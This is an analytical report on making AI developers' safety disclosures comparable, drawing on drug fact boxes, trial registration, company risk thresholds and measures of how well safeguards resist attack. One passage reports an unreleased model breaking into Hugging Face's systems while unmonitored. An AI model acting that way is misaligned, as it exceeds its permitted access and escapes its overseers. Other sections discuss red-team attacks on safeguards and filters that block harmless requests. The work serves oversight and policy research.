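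Real advertisements also report relative reductions. One claimed that Lipitor, a cholesterol drug, cut the risk of stroke "by nearly half". Over four years, the risk was 2.8 percent without the drug and 1.5 percent with it, a difference of 1.3 percentage points. (Schwartz and Woloshin mistakenly swap these two rates.) Wang and colleagues cite lecanemab, an Alzheimer's drug whose maker announced that it slowed patients' decline by 27 percent. The difference was 0.45 points on an 18-point scale. Those two figures imply that patients on the placebo declined by about 1.7 points in 18 months and patients on the drug by about 1.2.

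### Trials of the drug facts box

In 2009 Schwartz, Woloshin and their colleague Welch published two randomised trials of the facts box. According to the health website The Doctor Will See You Now, participants aged 35 to 70 received printed advertisements for two drugs. One group's advertisements included facts boxes, and the other's had the standard "brief summary". Participants then answered questions by mail about how well the drugs worked, their side effects and which drug was the better choice.

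In the first trial, 231 people compared two heartburn drugs. Of those who saw the box, 68 percent chose the objectively better drug, compared with 31 percent of those who saw the standard advertisements. KFF Health News' *Study Researches Ways of Getting Drug Information to Consumers* reports that the second trial had 219 participants and used a statin and the blood thinner Plavix. According to *Dartmouth Medicine*, 72 percent of the group with boxes correctly identified how much one of the drugs reduced heart attack risk. In the control group, 9 percent did, and 65 percent overestimated the benefit at least tenfold.

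These differences are large, but the trials changed format and content at once, because the box was a table and included figures on benefit that the standard summary lacked. *Risk communication in tables versus text* makes the same criticism of most research on such boxes. Schwartz and Woloshin also co-founded and held shares in a company, Informulary, so tests by other researchers are especially valuable.

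The FDA ran three such tests after Congress asked it, in the health care law of 2010, to decide whether advertisements should include a standard table. It describes them in its final report to Congress, the FDA's *Implementation of Section 3507 of the Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act*. One trial, with about 4,800 people who had high cholesterol, makes it possible to separate the effect of the figures from that of the table. Participants saw an advertisement for an invented drug and then, without looking back at it, had to report how many people in 100 it would help. Among those who saw a print version, the shares who answered correctly were:

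| What the advertisement contained | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No figures on benefit | 3 percent |
| A frequency, such as 65 out of 100, without a table or chart | 38 percent |
| The same frequency with a table | 52 percent |

Most of the gain therefore came from including a figure at all, and the table added less. In the second trial, 5,068 people with heartburn could look back at the advertisement while they answered. Between 75 and 89 percent of those who saw frequencies and percentages reported them correctly, depending on the question, compared with at most 23 percent of those who saw no figures. Adding the difference between drug and placebo, or a phrase such as "more likely", did not improve the results further.

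The third trial tested the comparison column with 2,000 people who had chronic pain. Those who saw a small difference between drug and placebo thought the drug was less beneficial than did those who saw a large difference. Readers therefore use the comparison when they have it, even though only about 40 percent could recall the placebo rate exactly.

In the cholesterol trial, the FDA showed some people a highly effective drug and others a weak one, with identical risks. People generally thought the effective drug was less risky. When a table shows benefits and harms together, the benefits may therefore affect how readers judge the harms.

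The same trial found that adding figures did not change people's attitude to the drug or their intention to take it. This does not necessarily contradict the 2009 heartburn trial, in which the box more than doubled the share of people who chose the better drug, because those participants chose between two drugs and the FDA's each judged only one. The FDA therefore did not test how well people choose between options, which is the task that matters most for comparing AI developers.

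### Why the FDA did not require the box

The FDA accepted that numbers help people understand a drug's benefits and risks, but it decided against requiring a standard table. Many drugs have several uses, and some have trials with conflicting results. When the agency's medical officers drafted sample tables, or "boxes", in a 2007–2008 pilot project, they found such drugs hard to summarise. A member of the agency's advisory committee asked, "How do we decide what gets in the box?" Choosing the largest or latest trial could mislead readers.

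Designing one format to suit every drug is difficult, but the FDA was wrong to conclude that it could not issue a rule without one. Its 2006 rule applied only to newer drugs and let the makers of older ones keep the old format. It could have required the box for drugs with one use and clear trial results, where it agreed that a table might work. Schwartz and Woloshin had already dealt with part of the problem by making a separate box for each use and writing a handbook on which results to include.

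In 2023 the FDA proposed a rule, *Medication Guides*, that would introduce a one-page sheet for patients with standard format and content. In July 2026 Wang, Woloshin and colleagues were still asking regulators to present benefits and harms side by side.

### Trials that never reached the journals

A well-designed table can still mislead if the company chooses which results go into it. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) measured this effect by comparing the FDA's records on 12 antidepressants with the journal articles available to doctors. A company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use to support an application, and must state its methods beforehand. The FDA's files therefore held the planned analysis and result of all 74 trials, which included 12,564 patients.

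| The FDA's judgment of the result | Trials | Published in line with that judgment | Published as positive despite it | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

Published articles presented 48 of 51 trials (94 percent) as positive, while the FDA judged 51 percent of all the trials, published or not, to be positive. In the 11 trials that journals presented as positive but the FDA did not, the result for the planned main outcome was not statistically significant. Nine of the articles left that result out, and two gave it less prominence than a more favourable one.

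Turner and colleagues also calculated how much the journals overstated the drugs' benefit. They measured the gap between drug and placebo in standard deviations, which allows trials with different scales to be combined. The average was 0.31 across all the trials in the FDA's files and 0.41 in the journals, an increase of about a third. For the published trials alone, the average in the FDA's files was 0.37. So roughly six-tenths of the exaggeration came from leaving out unpublished trials, and the rest came from articles that reported better results than the FDA's files did. The study can't show whether trials went unpublished because companies didn't submit articles, because journals rejected them, or both.

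Public registration is meant to prevent researchers from leaving tr results unpublished or replacing a trial's main outcome with another. Researchers enter a trial in a public registry before they enrol the first patient, and many medical journals refuse to publish trials that were registered later or not at all. Anyone can then look for registered trials without published results. If the registry entry names the main outcome, readers can also check whether the published article reports a different one.

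Reporting has improved since then, but not enough. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) found that journals had reported all 15 positive trials of newer antidepressants in line with the FDA's judgment, but only 7 of the 15 negative ones. In the older set, journals had done so for 3 of the 36 trials without a positive result. The newer numbers are small, and a comparison over time can't show that registration caused the change. Wang and colleagues find that positive results still reach journals faster, and that articles often report benefits and harms incompletely.

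### Applying this to AI test results

An AI developer can copy the comparison column directly. A model can look safe because its developer tested it on easier prompts, just as drug C looked good because its maker tested it on healthier people. A second model's result on the same prompts would reveal this, as the placebo column does for drug C. The closest match to a drug trial is an uplift study, which compares people's success rates with and without the model's help. A developer should report both rates, because "twice as likely to succeed" could mean a rise from 1 to 2 percent or from 40 to 80 percent.

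The FDA's objection also applies to AI, since a general-purpose model has far more uses than any drug. Schwartz and Woloshin's answer would suit AI too, with a separate table for each threat, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, rather than one for the whole model. Developers would be wise to leave out capability scores that impress customers, in case readers assume that a more capable model is safer, as they did with the more effective drug.

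Registration would need some adjustment, because developers run too many informal tests while building a model to register them all. The FDA's requirement covers only the trials that a company intends to use in its application, and a similar rule could cover only the tests that a developer will use to decide whether to release a model. Before testing began, the developer would file a list of these tests, with the main measure for each, outside the company. Developers who follow STREAM do state which results would have changed their conclusion, but they state this in the same report as the results, so readers can't check whether they decided it before seeing the results.

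The trials of the box offer weaker evidence about who would benefit. Most participants were members of the public judging medicines, while the main readers of AI safety reports are researchers, officials and corporate customers. The FDA consulted 596 physicians but asked them only to rank advertisements, so their answers don't show whether a table would improve an expert's decisions.

The biggest difference is that the Abilify box reports harm that happened to patients, such as akathisia, while most AI tests measure a stand-in for harm, such as a score on a virology test. Nobody knows how much real harm a given score implies. If a model gives a dangerous answer to 1 request in 1,000, it doesn't follow that 1 person in 1,000 is harmed.

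Medicine also uses stand-ins, called surrogate outcomes, and they are often misleading. In 2008 the FDA approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer because it had a modest effect on tumour growth. A later trial did not show that patients lived longer, and the agency withdrew the approval in 2011. Wang and colleagues report that fewer than a third of the new cancer drugs approved between 2006 and 2023 had evidence of longer overall survival. A drug company can run another trial to find out whether patients live longer, but no one can run a trial to find out whether a model with a high virology score would lead to an epidemic.

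A table of AI results needs a line explaining what each test stands in for and how closely the two are linked. Schwartz and Woloshin tested a similar explanation in a trial where 2,944 people chose between a drug that reduced heart attacks and one that only lowered cholesterol. Of those given a short note about surrogate outcomes, 71 percent chose the drug that reduced heart attacks, compared with 59 percent of those not given the note.

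## Comparing risk thresholds and promises in safety policies

Test results make AI safer only if developers act on them. In a safety policy, a developer states in advance which findings would count as dangerous and what it would then do. Two developers could report the same scores on the same tests and still differ greatly in caution, because one might hold back its model at a score that the other ignores.

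### The parts of an if-then rule

A complete rule has four parts: a measured sign of danger, a threshold for that measure, a safeguard that the developer must have in place once a model reaches the threshold, and a promise to pause if it can't provide the safeguard. Under a hypothetical rule for biological weapons, if novices using the model complete 30 percent of the steps needed to grow a dangerous virus, the developer's filters must stop 99 percent of expert attempts to get such help, and the developer won't release the model until they do.

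Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, call the first measure a key risk indicator and the second a key control indicator. They work at SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, and take the scheme from older industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They argue that both figures should follow from a risk tolerance, the greatest risk the developer will accept, expressed as the probability and severity of harm. Without a tolerance, nobody can tell whether blocking 99 percent of attacks is strict, because 10 get through if attackers make 1,000 attempts a year and 10,000 get through if they make a million.

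All 12 companies in the study scored below 25 percent on defining a risk tolerance, often because their policies set thresholds using words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any condition that an outsider could measure.

### Anthropic and OpenAI on biological weapons

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest when it updated its policy page on 2 December. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from 15 April 2025. It still seems to be the latest published version, although OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the policy. Both companies set a lower threshold for help with known weapons and a higher one that mainly concerns new weapons.

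| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | The model can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | The model can give people with a basic technical background "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats |
| Baseline for that help | Not stated | Tools available in 2021 |
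| Safeguard then required | Protections at least as strong as the company's existing ASL-3 measures | Security controls and misuse safeguards that meet the company's "High" standard, with the misuse safeguards in place before release |
| Higher threshold | A well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists able to develop a new weapon | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can itself make a regulated or new one without human help |
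| Baseline for that help | The best AI models of 2023 | Not stated |
| Safeguard then required | Protections of at least ASL-3 strength, extended to more uses, and advice to policymakers | A halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
| Test and score that would show a crossing | None named | None named |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group |

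OpenAI's and Anthropic's lower thresholds concern nearly the same kind of novice, but some models would cross only one of them. A model that could help a biology graduate grow a known virus but not spread it would probably cross OpenAI's threshold, which is about creating a threat, but might not cross Anthropic's, which is about both creating and deploying one. The companies also differ on the scale of harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic gives no figure for its lower threshold, and its higher one refers to events at least as bad as COVID-19.

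OpenAI's fixed baseline of 2021 is a strength because it prevents the "ratcheting" that McCaslin and colleagues warn about. Anthropic also fixes a baseline year for its higher threshold, but it chose 2023, when GPT-4 was already available. Anthropic's baseline therefore includes the kind of help GPT-4 gave, while OpenAI counts that help as added by AI for its lower threshold.

Neither policy gives a test score that would settle whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. Anthropic writes that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine this. OpenAI names its tests in its system cards rather than its policy. *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (OpenAI, 2026), for a model used in life-science research, lists a test of troubleshooting laboratory work and a "multi-select" virology test, apparently the harder form that SecureBio recommends. But readers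 can't tell from a list of tests which result would have changed the company's classification of the model.

The safeguards for Anthropic's lower threshold are easier to check, because the company promises to maintain protections that it already has and has described. These include filters at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers" (models that screen questions and answers for help with weapons), vetted access for trusted users, and rewards for people who find ways past the filters. OpenAI describes its High standard in an appendix with example safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the policy, approves of the general direction but says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

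The policies differ most at the higher threshold, where OpenAI promises a halt and Anthropic doesn't. Readers could easily miss this because Anthropic's table has one column for its own plans and another for its recommendations to the whole industry. For new biological weapons, the recommendation includes security of roughly "SL4", a demanding level on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic states that it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own, so quoting that column as the company's promise would misrepresent its policy.

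Anthropic promises to delay development in some circumstances, but only for models it calls "highly capable", which have crossed a separate threshold for automating AI research. A model that crossed only the biological threshold would not trigger the promised delay. The company says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases.

Insiders decide whether to go ahead at both companies. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help govern the company, normally learn of it afterward. The board and the trust must both approve the decision if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. At OpenAI, leaders can reject the advisory group's recommendation, and a board committee oversees them.

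Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI used other kinds of threshold in the policies they published in 2025, which they may have replaced since:

- Google DeepMind set its first threshold at help for attackers with low to medium resources that would add expected harm on a severe scale.
- Meta asked whether its model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a particular threat scenario, so a model that offered no more than existing tools would not qualify.
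- xAI set a limit on behaviour, under which its model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions.

A developer could meet xAI's limit by training a very capable model to refuse. Refusals would not affect whether that model reached Google DeepMind's threshold, which concerns what a model is able to do. If both companies announced that their models were "below the threshold", the statements would mean different things.

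### What happened when a model reached a threshold

OpenAI has since had to apply the rule for its higher threshold, Critical, though for cyberattacks rather than biology. For both risks, the rule requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In the summer of 2026, after testing its upcoming model Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 18 August the company had paused about two weeks of training aimed at deployment and put its largest training run on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model and would need stronger safeguards. OpenAI released the model that month.

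The rule plainly had some effect, since OpenAI told the public about the danger before release and slowed down, somewhat to its own disadvantage. Yet an outsider would struggle to judge whether it kept its promise. The policy doesn't define "further development", so a reader can't tell whether pausing some kinds of training was enough. The halt also ends once OpenAI itself has specified the safeguards, and the April 2025 policy specified none for Critical models. OpenAI therefore had to set the standard after it had built the model that needed it, and readers had no earlier standard for comparison.

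OpenAI acted when it could not rule the ability out, without waiting for proof. This more cautious approach makes a rule apply much more often. A company that acts only on firm evidence could publish an identically worded threshold and reach it months later.

The other event behind the rewrite occurred during testing, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Constantin, OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. In the 2025 policy, the safeguards for a model with High cyber abilities apply to release and to large-scale use inside the company, so they might not cover a model still being tested. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it uses reinforcement learning to train a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, which takes about 20 percent more computing.

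### SaferAI's study of 12 policies

Several groups had tried to compare policies more systematically before the SaferAI study. METR catalogued common elements, such as capability thresholds, security for model weights and conditions for halting, without scoring them. In 2024, Alaga and colleagues proposed a rubric for grading policies from A to F on seven criteria, but did not apply it. A grade for something as broad as "robustness" leaves a company unsure what to change, so Stelling and colleagues broke such qualities down into smaller questions.

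One assessment scores the policies that 12 companies published after the Seoul summit against 65 weighted criteria, for a total of 780 judgments. Each judgment comes with a score, quotations from the policy, the reasoning and a suggested improvement, so readers can dispute one without having to accept or reject the whole ranking. Indexes that grade whole companies cover many more practices, but usually in less detail.

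One criterion is whether the company has an executive specifically responsible for risk. Anthropic scored 75 percent because it describes such a role, the Responsible Scaling Officer, in detail. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25 percent for mentioning a related role without describing it properly. The median score was zero. Scores depend on what a company's policy contains, so a company with a powerful risk officer would score zero if its policy never mentioned the post.

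Overall scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" by taking the best score that any company achieved on each criterion, much as Reed and colleagues did for test reports. A company that copied every best practice of its peers would score 54 percent:

| Group of criteria | Median | Peer ceiling |
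|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who audits | 20 percent | 75 percent |
| Treatment of risks, such as safeguards and monitoring | 21 percent | 54 percent |
| Identification of risks | 16 percent | 47 percent |
| Analysis of risks, including tolerances and thresholds | 17 percent | 39 percent |

A company that copied the best practices of its peers would score highest on governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas methods for analysing AI risks are still developing. Copying would help least with thresholds, which matter most for comparing policies, because no company does well on them.

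The low totals are measured against a benchmark from a 2025 proposal led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study. The benchmark reflects what nuclear power and aviation achieved after decades of practice. A score of 18 percent does not mean that a company manages 18 percent of its risks. Stelling and colleagues name three limits: companies may not do what they have written, the study checks whether a commitment is present but not how good it is, and the scoring involves subjective judgment.

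The scores also go out of date quickly. SaferAI published the study in December 2025, and Anthropic replaced its policy two months later. Anthropic's score of 34 percent therefore applies to the old policy, which included a promise the company has since withdrawn.

### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. But in an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic wrote that if it couldn't provide the required safeguards immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until it could. Temporary measures could therefore replace a pause, and Anthropic decided what level of risk was acceptable.

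Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the unilateral promise. Anthropic says it made the change because the danger to society depends on all developers together. If one developer paused while the others carried on, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this had not yet happened, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

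Three conditional commitments took the promise's place:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay as needed until it does |
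| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Neither promise of delay applies when several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. Yet this is the situation that worried Anthropic, and probably the one in which the public would most want somebody to slow down.

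Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He describes flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle. GovAI, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, is more sympathetic. It considers honesty about constraints better than commitments a company won't follow, but fears that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

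GovAI has a point, but its argument depends on a prediction that Anthropic would eventually have broken the old promise. If it had, outsiders would at least have seen the breach and could have asked for an explanation, whereas the same decision to carry on would break no promise under the new policy.

In return, Anthropic added a useful disclosure requirement. If it considers the risk from the whole industry high and justifies going ahead partly by what competitors are doing, it must publish its comparison with them and explain how this affected its decision. It also now publishes regular risk reports. GovAI welcomes them but points out that they still rely largely on the company's account of itself.

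Nine months after rewriting its policy, Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive describes the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral, but calls a stop to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The pause shows that a company can act cautiously without having promised to. But nobody could have worked out from the policy when such a pause would come, and the policy gives no condition for ending it.

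### What a change log reveals

The current text of a policy doesn't show readers what earlier versions required. Anthropic's first policy required a round of tests every three months. In 2024 the company finished one round three days late, and the next version of its policy extended the interval to six months. To someone who read only the new version, the company would have appeared to be comfortably within its own rules. The missed deadline is public because Anthropic (2026) listed it among several lapses, explaining that the extra days had allowed better testing and that the shorter interval encouraged rushed work. That explanation may well be right, but to judge it, readers need to know about both the missed deadline and the change in interval.

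Anthropic's log lists other changes that are hard to spot in the policy itself. In March 2025 the company dropped a commitment to define the tests for its next safety level before it built models that reached the current one. Two months later it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security has to stop. It gave reasons for both changes.

Even a good log may not show whether a rule has become stricter. In the entry for May 2026, Anthropic states that it revised its threshold for new biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", which could describe a stricter threshold or a looser one. To find out, a reader has to open the redline, a copy of the policy with the changes marked. Anthropic published redlines for its small updates of April and May 2026, but at the end of May its page had none for version 3.0, which was a complete rewrite. The log's entry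 for that version is two sentences long and refers readers to a separate post.

Companies may also describe a narrower policy in favourable terms. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating persuasion, a model's power to change people's beliefs and actions, as one of its main risk categories. Its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), described the update as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found unconvincing. Readers who saw only the new list of categories would not have known that there was a change to dispute.

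Stelling and colleagues found several revisions that made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. They conclude that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily distinguish sensible adaptation from a lower standard. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on policy changes since the previous report, which at least makes them visible to people who would never open a log.

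### Precise promises and changing knowledge

Developers have good reasons to avoid exact numbers. A fixed test can stop working without anyone noticing, as the virology scores from 2025 show. Suppose OpenAI had promised to strengthen its safeguards once a model scored 65 percent on the single-answer version of the virology test. Both o1 and o3 scored 59 percent, so the promise would not have applied to either, even though o3 did clearly better on the harder version.

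Anthropic has had similar trouble with its own rules. Its first policy required tests to leave a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in computing power, but it found that nobody could yet predict abilities that precisely. It revised its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February, it had reported that ruling out an earlier version of this threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like.

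But vague promises also cause problems. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to their most serious steps, including a pause. Outsiders can't predict what such a company will do or determine afterwards whether it kept its word. Vagueness also removes one of the main benefits that supporters expected from these policies, which was to make developers work urgently on safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped METR develop the idea in 2023, gives this as the first goal. A company won't hurry to meet a deadline that it can interpret away. California can now fine large developers for breaking their own policies, which gives them another reason to promise little.

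A developer can commit to a result and leave the method open, so the conflict is smaller than it looks. In February 2026, Anthropic set a public goal to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding ways past its filters against chemical and biological weapons that did at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed the goal on 6 October, using an automated system that it compared with reward programmes run between April and September. Anthropic assessed the result itself, and it describes such goals as less than hard commitments. Still, the goal had a deadline, a standard and a recorded outcome, and Anthropic was free to choose the technique.

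Thresholds could work the same way. The policy would describe the danger in general terms. When the developer registered its tests for a new model, as drug companies register trials, it would add the scores that count as crossing the threshold. The developer could then choose better tests for the next model without rewriting the policy.

Promises that depend on competitors need precision even more. Anthropic has to know how much its rivals have reduced risk in order to match them, and it acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. OpenAI has a similar problem, because it said in 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Companies whose precautions depend on those of their rivals have a direct interest in comparable disclosures.

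### Fields for comparing two policies

Developers don't have to adopt the same threshold, but each must give enough detail for a reader to see where the thresholds differ. The differences between Anthropic and OpenAI, and the problems in the Astra case, suggest these fields:

| Field | What the developer should state |
|---|---|
| Version | The number, the effective date and the models covered |
| Threat | The attacker's skill and resources, the kind of weapon, and whether the rule covers making it, obtaining it or using it |
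| Harm | The smallest number of deaths or amount of damage that counts |
| Baseline | The year and the tools against which the developer measures the model's help |
| Evidence | The tests and scores that would show a crossing, and whether failure to rule one out is enough |
| Safeguard | The result that the safeguard must achieve, with the test that would show it |
| Stage | Whether the safeguard applies during training, testing, use inside the company or release |
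| Pause | Which activities stop, and what has to happen before they resume |
| Decision | Who decides, who only advises and who can block the decision |
| Competitors | Whether other companies' conduct can loosen the rule, and what would count as evidence of it |
| Changes | The old and new wording, the reason, and whether the rule became stricter or looser |

Developers could fill in most of these fields without new scientific research. OpenAI could add a baseline year to its higher threshold, and Anthropic could add one to its lower threshold, in a single sentence each. The evidence and safeguards fields are harder because a developer may have no figure it can defend. In that case, it should write "not set", much as a drug company must write "none" when a medicine has no known contraindications. A reader comparing two policies would then at least know that the developer had left the number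 open.

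## Reporting how well safeguards work

A developer can put every promised safeguard in place and still stop few attacks. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute collected what developers had published about the safeguards on their latest models. OpenAI listed refusal training, classifiers that monitor conversations in real time, and action against accounts that break its rules. xAI listed filters for requests about biological and chemical weapons. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off an early warning for cyberattacks, and the company responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. These disclosures show that OpenAI and xAI both screen for dangerous requests, but not whose screening is harder to get past.

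The difference can be large. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, tested four models under identical conditions to measure how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 withstood the attacks, while the safeguards on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300. These models are newer than those in the 2025 list, so their safeguards may differ too.

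Developers should have some figures on strength already. OpenAI's policy, for example, calls for an internal "Safeguards Report" that includes the measured effect of each safeguard. Six quantities would let outsiders compare developers:

| Quantity | What the developer should state | What a reader could get wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | The number of failures and attempts, and what counted as each | "No failures" could mean 30 attempts or 30,000 |
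| Testers' effort | Their hours, budget, skill and access | An afternoon's work by staff looks like a month's work by experts |
| Coverage | The share of traffic that passes through the safeguard | A strong filter may be off for some customers |
| Harmless requests blocked | The share blocked, and how the developer chose the requests | A model that refuses everything looks safest |
| Repair time | The days from the first report of a weakness to a confirmed fix | A weakness open for months looks like one closed in a day |
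| Incidents after release | Their number, severity and dates, and how much use the developer monitors | A developer that doesn't look for misuse finds none |

### What "no failures" can show

If testers make *n* attempts to get past a safeguard and each has the same chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is the highest success rate for attempts that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence when all *n* have failed. For more than about 30 attempts, this is close to 3 divided by *n*, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

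| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest plausible failure rate | Successes this would allow in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5 percent | 950 |
| 300 | 1.0 percent | About 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent | About 10 |

If a developer reports no failures in 300 attempts, its safeguard could still have a true failure rate of about 1 in 100. At that rate, someone who tried a few hundred times would probably get past it.

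A developer that reports some failures may have better evidence that its safeguard works than one that reports none. A safeguard that fails twice in 1,000 attempts has a highest plausible failure rate of about 0.6 percent, compared with 9.5 percent for a rival's safeguard that never fails in 30 attempts. A reader who saw only the failure counts would rank the two in the wrong order.

### Testers who learn as they go

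This arithmetic assumes that the attempts are independent. Attempts from a fixed list of varied requests come fairly close to being independent. But skilled testers give up on approaches that fail and develop the ones that nearly work, so their later attempts are more likely to succeed than their first.

Testers also try one idea many times with small changes. Suppose 300 attempts consist of ten ideas in 30 versions each, and all versions of an idea succeed or fail together. Then the testers have run only ten independent tests, and the highest plausible failure rate is 26 percent instead of 1 percent. Real tests probably fall between these extremes, but a reader can't tell where unless the developer reports how many distinct approaches the testers tried.

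In a public contest, success at getting past safeguards can be spread very unevenly among participants. The testing company Gray Swan pays people to look for weaknesses in anonymous models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 4,508 participants in one contest, who sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. About 2.8 percent of the messages got past a safeguard, but only 1,179 people, roughly a quarter, succeeded even once, and they averaged 133 successes each. If every message had the same 2.8 percent chance, anyone who sent 100 would almost certainly have succeeded at least once. Many of the others may have stopped after a few messages, but skill and earlier discoveries must have mattered too.

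An average failure rate doesn't show how well safeguards work against either a casual user or a determined attacker. To assess them against a determined attacker, readers need to know how long the best tester took to get past them, or how much it cost. FAR.AI tried to measure this. If no tester succeeds, the test gives only a minimum cost, so the developer also has to state how much the testers spent before they stopped.

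Developers should also report results for ordinary requests separately from results for deliberate attacks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings on the AILuminate safety benchmark under standard use, but every model performed worse when testers tried to get past the safeguards.

### Weak layers and gaps in coverage

Most products have several safeguards in a row, and a strong one can hide a weak one. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an example from an OpenAI model. On SecureBio's task about evading DNA suppliers' checks, every version with full production safeguards refused all requests. An early version without the separate classifiers that screen for dangerous biology refused only 2.1 percent of requests, although earlier models in the same set-up had refused all of them.

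SecureBio reported the weakness to OpenAI on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. The new version refused every request even without the classifiers, so OpenAI repaired the weakness in about a week, before it released the model on 17 November. Readers can compare that with another developer's repair time only if both are measured between the same start and end points. A company that counts from the day its engineers confirm a problem will seem faster than one that counts from the day a tester reports it.

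The weak layer mattered because, as SecureBio points out, a developer may disable the classifiers for trusted customers, and attackers may get past them. The share of traffic a filter covers can easily matter more than how strong the filter is. If a filter stops 99 percent of the harmful requests it checks but only 80 percent of traffic passes through it, about 21 percent of harmful requests get through, assuming they are spread evenly across all traffic. Attackers who know which traffic is unfiltered will get more through.

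### Harmless requests and changes after launch

A stricter filter usually blocks more harmless requests. Because harmful requests are rare, even a small error rate can mean that most blocked requests are harmless. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 99 percent of those but also blocks 1 percent of harmless ones. It will block about 100 harmless requests for each harmful one. Developers have good commercial reasons to loosen such a filter after launch, and the system card may not show the change.

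SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks both sides of this trade-off over time. BioTIER is a set of 542 biology prompts written by specialists. A model should refuse the hazardous prompts for general users and answer those that are harmless or close to the boundary.

| Model | Period | Hazardous prompts refused | Harmless and borderline prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
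| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 October to 5 November 2026 | Steady at about 99 percent | From 37.3 to 56.7 percent |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | Early October to early November 2026 | From 88.5 to about 80 percent | Up slightly, at 97 to 99 percent |
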